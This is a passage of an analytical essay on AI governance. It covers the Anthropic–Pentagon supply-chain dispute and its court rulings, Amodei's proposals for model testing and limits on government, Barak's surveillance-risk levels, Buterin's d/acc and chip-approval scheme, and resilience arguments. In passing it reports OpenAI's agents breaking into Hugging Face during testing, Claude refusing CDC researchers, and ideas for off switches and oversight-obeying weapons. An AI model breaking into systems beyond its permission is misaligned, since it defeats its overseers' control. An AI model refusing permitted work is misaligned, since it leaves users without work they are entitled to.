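That fall, the department asked for new terms that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that AI makes it possible to surveil Americans in ways that existing law doesn't address, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, called these concerns "understandable" but wouldn't give a supplier a veto over the military. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production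 Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei, justified it in a memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war and complained that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. The next day, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract.

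### Two courts, two answers

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin ruled for the company on August 27. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic couldn't access a model after delivering it, and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI system whose workings nobody fully understands. Its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and that they hadn't let the company respond before they acted. She added that the department was free to buy AI from someone else.

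On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law before Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law before the D.C. Circuit covers manipulation by "any person". The majority decided that the government didn't need to show bad intent and that Anthropic's training of Claude could limit the military's use of it. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

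According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. Both incidents look weaker as evidence in Lin's account. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The objection was a comment by an unnamed executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

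Lin's ruling still blocks the broad ban, but the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force for defense contracts. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

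Other officials have kept working with the company. In December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted US public-sector security teams can now use Claude Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud.

### Whether a company should set the terms

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, thinks elected leaders, not corporate executives, should regulate the military. Even a rule against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting, so a supplier that writes such a rule gets a say in those decisions. Responding to Lin's ruling, Thayer (2026) likewise argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military can't plan with confidence if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

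Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, accepts this as a possible reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but not as a reason to try to destroy the company, because being free to refuse work you think is wrong is part of living in a democracy. He also cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to say the military should use it however it wants.

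The analyst Ben Thompson argues instead that no government will tolerate a private company building something as powerful as Amodei says AI will be. Wiblin answers that predicting how powerful people will behave doesn't justify their behavior. He adds that a government that feared this would have regulated the whole industry rather than punishing one company over a contract.

Luckey's objection is strongest when a supplier decides case by case. Michael said that in one meeting Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a ban. No general would want to make that call during a battle. But the military can plan around a fixed ban it knows about in advance, and choose another supplier if the ban gets in the way.

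That option is also why company bans protect citizens so little. A government can buy from whichever vendor has the fewest scruples, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others to choose from. In this case, OpenAI took the Pentagon's business but kept similar bans. Its contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI also says that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". Unlike Anthropic, it can run its own safeguards and have its own engineers on site. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival that had just won the contract.

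The D.C. Circuit's ruling could weaken such bans at every supplier. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government may now be able to use the law against American companies whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would also be a supply-chain risk for refusing to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. If the ruling stands, OpenAI's bans may last only as long as the Pentagon tolerates them.

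### Amodei's checks on governments and companies

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes rules against both dangers. To protect the public from powerful models, he wants outside experts to test the largest ones for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control of the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, as American aviation regulators can ground an unsafe plane.

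He also proposes limits on the government itself:

- Courts, or a panel of lawyers, could switch off fully autonomous weapons. Developers might also train the weapons to obey legitimate oversight.
- Nobody could use such weapons inside the United States, including the police.
- The government could no longer buy bulk data about Americans from private companies and analyze it for surveillance or law enforcement.
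- Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, would have a right to AI help at least as good as the government's.

Amodei wouldn't fully entrust powerful AI to companies either, and he notes that the East India Company took on some of the powers of a state. He recommends outside bodies that hold AI companies to their mission, like the trust that helps govern his own company.

His two sets of rules are in tension, because an agency that can block a dangerous model could also block the model of a company that annoys the president. Amodei would limit the power to the four risks and add protections against favoritism, but he doesn't describe them. His company's experience suggests how hard they would be to write. Lin found that officials had used a law meant for saboteurs against a critic, and the D.C. Circuit deferred to officials' judgment on the other law because national security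 was involved. A requirement to publish the test results would help, since a ban on a model that had passed its tests would be harder to defend in court.

The ban on using autonomous weapons at home looks like the most useful limit on government, because the rule is clear and a government could hardly hide drones firing on a crowd. An off switch is less reliable, because a ruler who planned to ignore the courts could have his engineers remove it first. Weapons built to identify legitimate authority would have to do so during a coup, when people disagree about who holds it. Equal AI help would benefit someone facing a politically motivated tax audit, but not someone who doesn't know the government is watching. All four proposals assume working courts and legislatures, so they would not help people living under a dictatorship.

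### Measuring surveillance as a catastrophic risk

Barak, writing on Windows on Theory, wants AI companies to treat the risk of mass surveillance as they treat the risks of biological weapons and hacking, by setting a danger level, testing each new model against it and adding safeguards if a model reaches it. He would include using AI to collect and analyze people's data in bulk, to identify people in supposedly anonymous data, and to automate high-stakes decisions such as whom to prosecute. Researchers have recently shown that language models can identify people in such data on a large scale. He reasons that AI researchers are good at improving whatever they can measure.

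Safeguards against mass surveillance don't have to be perfect, because mass surveillance happens on a huge scale. If a filter catches one forbidden request in a thousand, an official who sends a million requests to spy on a million citizens will set it off about a thousand times. But a lone attacker who needs the answer to one dangerous biology question will almost certainly get it.

Measuring how dangerous a model is for surveillance is harder than Barak suggests. A test of biological danger checks for rare expertise that a model may lack. But surveillance requires reading, summarizing and matching records, which any good office assistant can do, so every useful model would probably reach the danger level. Companies would then have to monitor how customers use the models, but governments do their most worrying work on secret networks. The version of Claude that the Pentagon used gave prompts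 a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

Barak acknowledges that secrecy is a problem, since the public might never have heard of the National Security Agency's mass surveillance if Edward Snowden hadn't leaked it. He was glad that OpenAI's contract would at first exclude the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and he relies on OpenAI's engineers to notice abuse. But an engineer with a security clearance who noticed abuse might have to break the law to tell the public. A government could also avoid the company's checks by training its own model or downloading an open-weight one. Barak's proposal would therefore work best in democracies that buy their AI from private companies. He also has an obvious interest in defending the contract because OpenAI employs him.

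### Defenses for whoever attacks

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took another approach in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, which he called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants people to speed up the development of technologies that make defense easier than attack, above all those that work without a powerful central authority. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains made it easy to defend and so helped it stay free. Modern equivalents would include clean indoor air, secure software, encryption and better ways for the public to check disputed claims.

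For disease, this approach reduces the danger from both governments and individuals. On Snyder-Beattie's best guesses, private attackers account for 80 percent of the risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe. A rule on access to biological tools that stopped half of those attackers and nobody else would therefore cut the total risk by 40 percent. Clean air and masks work the same way whether a disease came from a cult or a state laboratory, so if they prevented half of the catastrophes from each source, they would cut the total risk by 50 percent.

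Most of the people in Rummel's count, however, died in famines, camps and mass shootings, which air filters don't prevent. The part of Buterin's list that is useful against a murderous government is information technology, which helps people learn what their rulers are doing and organize in secret. But encryption also hides terrorist plots, so this defense against governments helps dangerous small groups a little. Buterin would accept that tradeoff, but it means his approach doesn't always help against both dangers.

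In a 2025 follow-up, *d/acc: one year later*, he suggested a stronger measure in case legal liability for AI companies wasn't enough. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. The bodies could approve all the chips or none, so no government could shut down its rivals' chips and keep its own running. The system might cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. It would restrain the largest actors much more than the smallest, since ordinary computers would be exempt. It would fail if a country secretly made chips that didn't need approval.

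Narayanan and Kapoor are more skeptical of controls. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue for resilience over nonproliferation, meaning that societies should get better at absorbing harm instead of trying to keep powerful models scarce. They doubt that scarcity can last and, like Howard, worry that it would give a few companies too much power. They also warn that everyone would then depend on the same few systems, so one flaw could harm millions of people.

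Narayanan and Kapoor also think the model is often the wrong place to stop misuse. A model asked for a persuasive email has no way to determine whether it will go to willing customers or scam victims, while an email filter can check who sent it, where its links lead and how many people received it. They would therefore strengthen email filters, web browsers and laboratory controls. Their idea of resilience also includes a free press and public institutions with technical expertise, which were among the checks that Rummel thought kept governments from killing.

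They are confident partly because they believe AI will spread through the economy slowly, over decades, leaving time to adapt. So far, attackers have adapted faster than their victims, as the August attack through unpatched print-management software showed. Neither limits on access nor resilience prevented that attack.

More defensive work is possible. unwire.hk reports that some participants in Anthropic's early-access program counted at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July. At Booz Allen, a defense contractor, one analyst reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. But Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed, and it expects checking them to become the main bottleneck. Resilience depends on people doing such work, and many organizations have few people to spare for it.

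### Governments as their own overseers

Many of these proposals need a government to carry them out. On September 29, 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a much weaker arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court.

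Outside auditors might catch careless testing, such as the testing that let OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, so the accord could make accidents and model theft somewhat less likely. It does nothing about the danger Amodei and Barak fear from governments, because it covers only the companies' conduct, and no auditor checks what the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies do with the models they buy.

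The officials in charge also have their own interests. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, at the head of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The NSA runs the government's voluntary tests of advanced models, Broadband Breakfast reports. It has the expertise, but it also uses such models itself, and a spy agency is unlikely to warn that a model is too good at spying.

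Governments can still restrain themselves when their parts are independent enough to disagree. A judge blocked Hegseth's broad ban for more than five months before striking it down. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the narrower designation because it didn't want to manage the military's AI suppliers during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Courts are therefore a check on government, but probably a weak one in wartime, when Rummel would have worried most.

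Congress could pass a law against mass domestic surveillance with AI. Unlike a contract or a voluntary accord, it would bind every supplier and every agency, and it would answer Luckey's objection because elected representatives would have set the terms. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. A surveillance law would still depend on officials to report their own secret programs, but it would give judges and whistleblowers a clear rule to cite.

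The table below contains judgments about the main proposals for governing AI and biological tools, because nobody has measured most of their effects.

| Measure | Danger from small groups | Abuse by governments |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Lower | Little change |
| Safeguards on AI models and monitoring of users | Lower, until similar open-weight models appear | Higher if officials get the records |
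| Short delays before public release | Lower if defenders use the time | Little change |
| Long-term ban on powerful open-weight models | Lower | Higher, unless many countries and companies have strong AI |
| Powerful models open to everyone | Higher, especially in biology | Somewhat lower |
| Constant surveillance of everyone | Lower if it works | Much higher |
| Outside testing, with power to block a model | Lower | Higher if officials can use it against critics |
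| Company bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Little change | Slightly lower while suppliers keep them |
| Laws limiting how the state uses AI | Little change | Lower where courts enforce them |
| AI companies tracking surveillance risk | Little change | Slightly lower in democracies |
| Clean air, masks and faster vaccines | Lower | Little change, except for biological attacks |
| Faster software fixes | Lower | Lower, because spying gets harder |
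| Voluntary White House accord | Slightly lower | Little change |
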